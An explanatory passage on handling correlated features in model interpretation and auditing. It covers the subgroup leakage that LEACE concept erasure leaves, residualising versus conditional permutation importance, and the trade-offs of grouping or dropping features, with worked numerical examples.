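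Even a successful linear erasure can leave the attribute visible within subgroups. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without, and a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Residualising the score on the tube subtracts 0.6 for every patient with a tube, so both groups average 0.2. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the new score is 0.4 for those with a tube and 1 for those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can now tell from the score whether a patient has a tube, which was not possible with the original score.

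He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this conflict for yes-or-no tasks and attributes. If the task and attribute are associated, no erasure can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. In real chest X-rays, the tube was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers' variant instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost under LEACE, while leakage within diagnoses stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

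### A retrained model is a different model

An auditor usually wants to know what an existing model does. Feeding residuals into that model doesn't show this, because it changes the predictions. If the model is 3X1 + X2 and the auditor replaces X1 with its residual R1, which is 0.2 for the case (1, 1), the prediction for that case is 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 instead of 4.

Training a new model on the residuals gives sensible predictions, but its importance scores describe the new model rather than the original. Suppose a lender uses the model 3.8X1, which ignores X2. An auditor who regresses the outcome on R1 and X2 gets a coefficient of 3.4 for X2 and could wrongly report that the lender relies on it. With a random forest, even the predictions change, because a split on X1 divides the data along a vertical line in a plot of X2 against X1, while a split on R1 divides it along a slanted line.

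Belrose and colleagues observed how much retraining can matter. They predicted people's professions from embeddings of their biographies and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between women and men in the same profession:

| Embeddings and classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
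| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier restored some accuracy but also most of the gap. LEACE equalises averages over all professions together, so differences within a profession can remain, and a refitted classifier can learn to use them.

Conditional permutation needs no retraining because it adds the predicted part back after shuffling the residuals. Its score of 6.48 for X1 therefore describes the model in use.

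### Grouping and dropping features

Instead of transforming correlated features, an analyst can score them together, average them or leave some out. In the running example, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Explained variance | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Replace X1 with R1 | 14.8 | The original meanings of X1 and of X2's coefficient |
| Keep both features and score them as a group | 14.8 | Separate scores |
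| Use the average of X1 and X2 | 14.4 | Separate scores and separate weights |
| Drop X2 | 14.44 | A score for X2, and the original meaning of X1's coefficient |
| Drop X1 | 11.56 | A score for X1, and the original meaning of X2's coefficient |

Grouping works well for near-duplicates because the data contain much more information about the pair than about either member. At a correlation of 0.99, with 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the sum of the two coefficients is 4, with a standard error of 0.1, and their difference is 2, with a standard error of 1.4. The analyst can therefore be confident that the pair matters, but not about which feature matters more. Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compares isolating correlated features with copying a column and asking for the separate effect of each copy.

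Molnar also warns that analysing features in groups is often too crude. A joint score for two similar genes doesn't help a biologist decide which one to study. Wurm and Fisicaro make the same objection to averaging two similar variables that represent competing theories. It can also be unclear where a group ends. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, and so do X2 and X3, the correlation between X1 and X3 can be as low as 0.28. Any cut-off for a group is then somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of cut-offs for residualising, where Wurm and Fisicaro found one study that used 0.3 and another that used 0.5.

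Dropping a feature makes the model simpler and cheaper to use, but the remaining features then account for part of what it explained. Vanhove gives the example of predicting reading ability in a foreign language from tests of grammar and vocabulary. With both tests in the model, the grammar coefficient measures how reading ability differs with grammar among learners with equal vocabulary. If the vocabulary test is dropped, it measures this difference among learners whatever their vocabulary. Vanhove argues that the choice between these models should depend on the research question, and that a high correlation is no reason to switch from one to the other.

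The accuracy of a model with a dropped feature also depends on the correlation staying the same. Without X2, the best model is 3.8X1, and its squared error is only 0.36 higher than that of the full model. If the same model is applied to a population where the features are uncorrelated, the difference rises to 1.64, because the extra 0.8 in the coefficient no longer compensates for the missing X2 and instead adds error.
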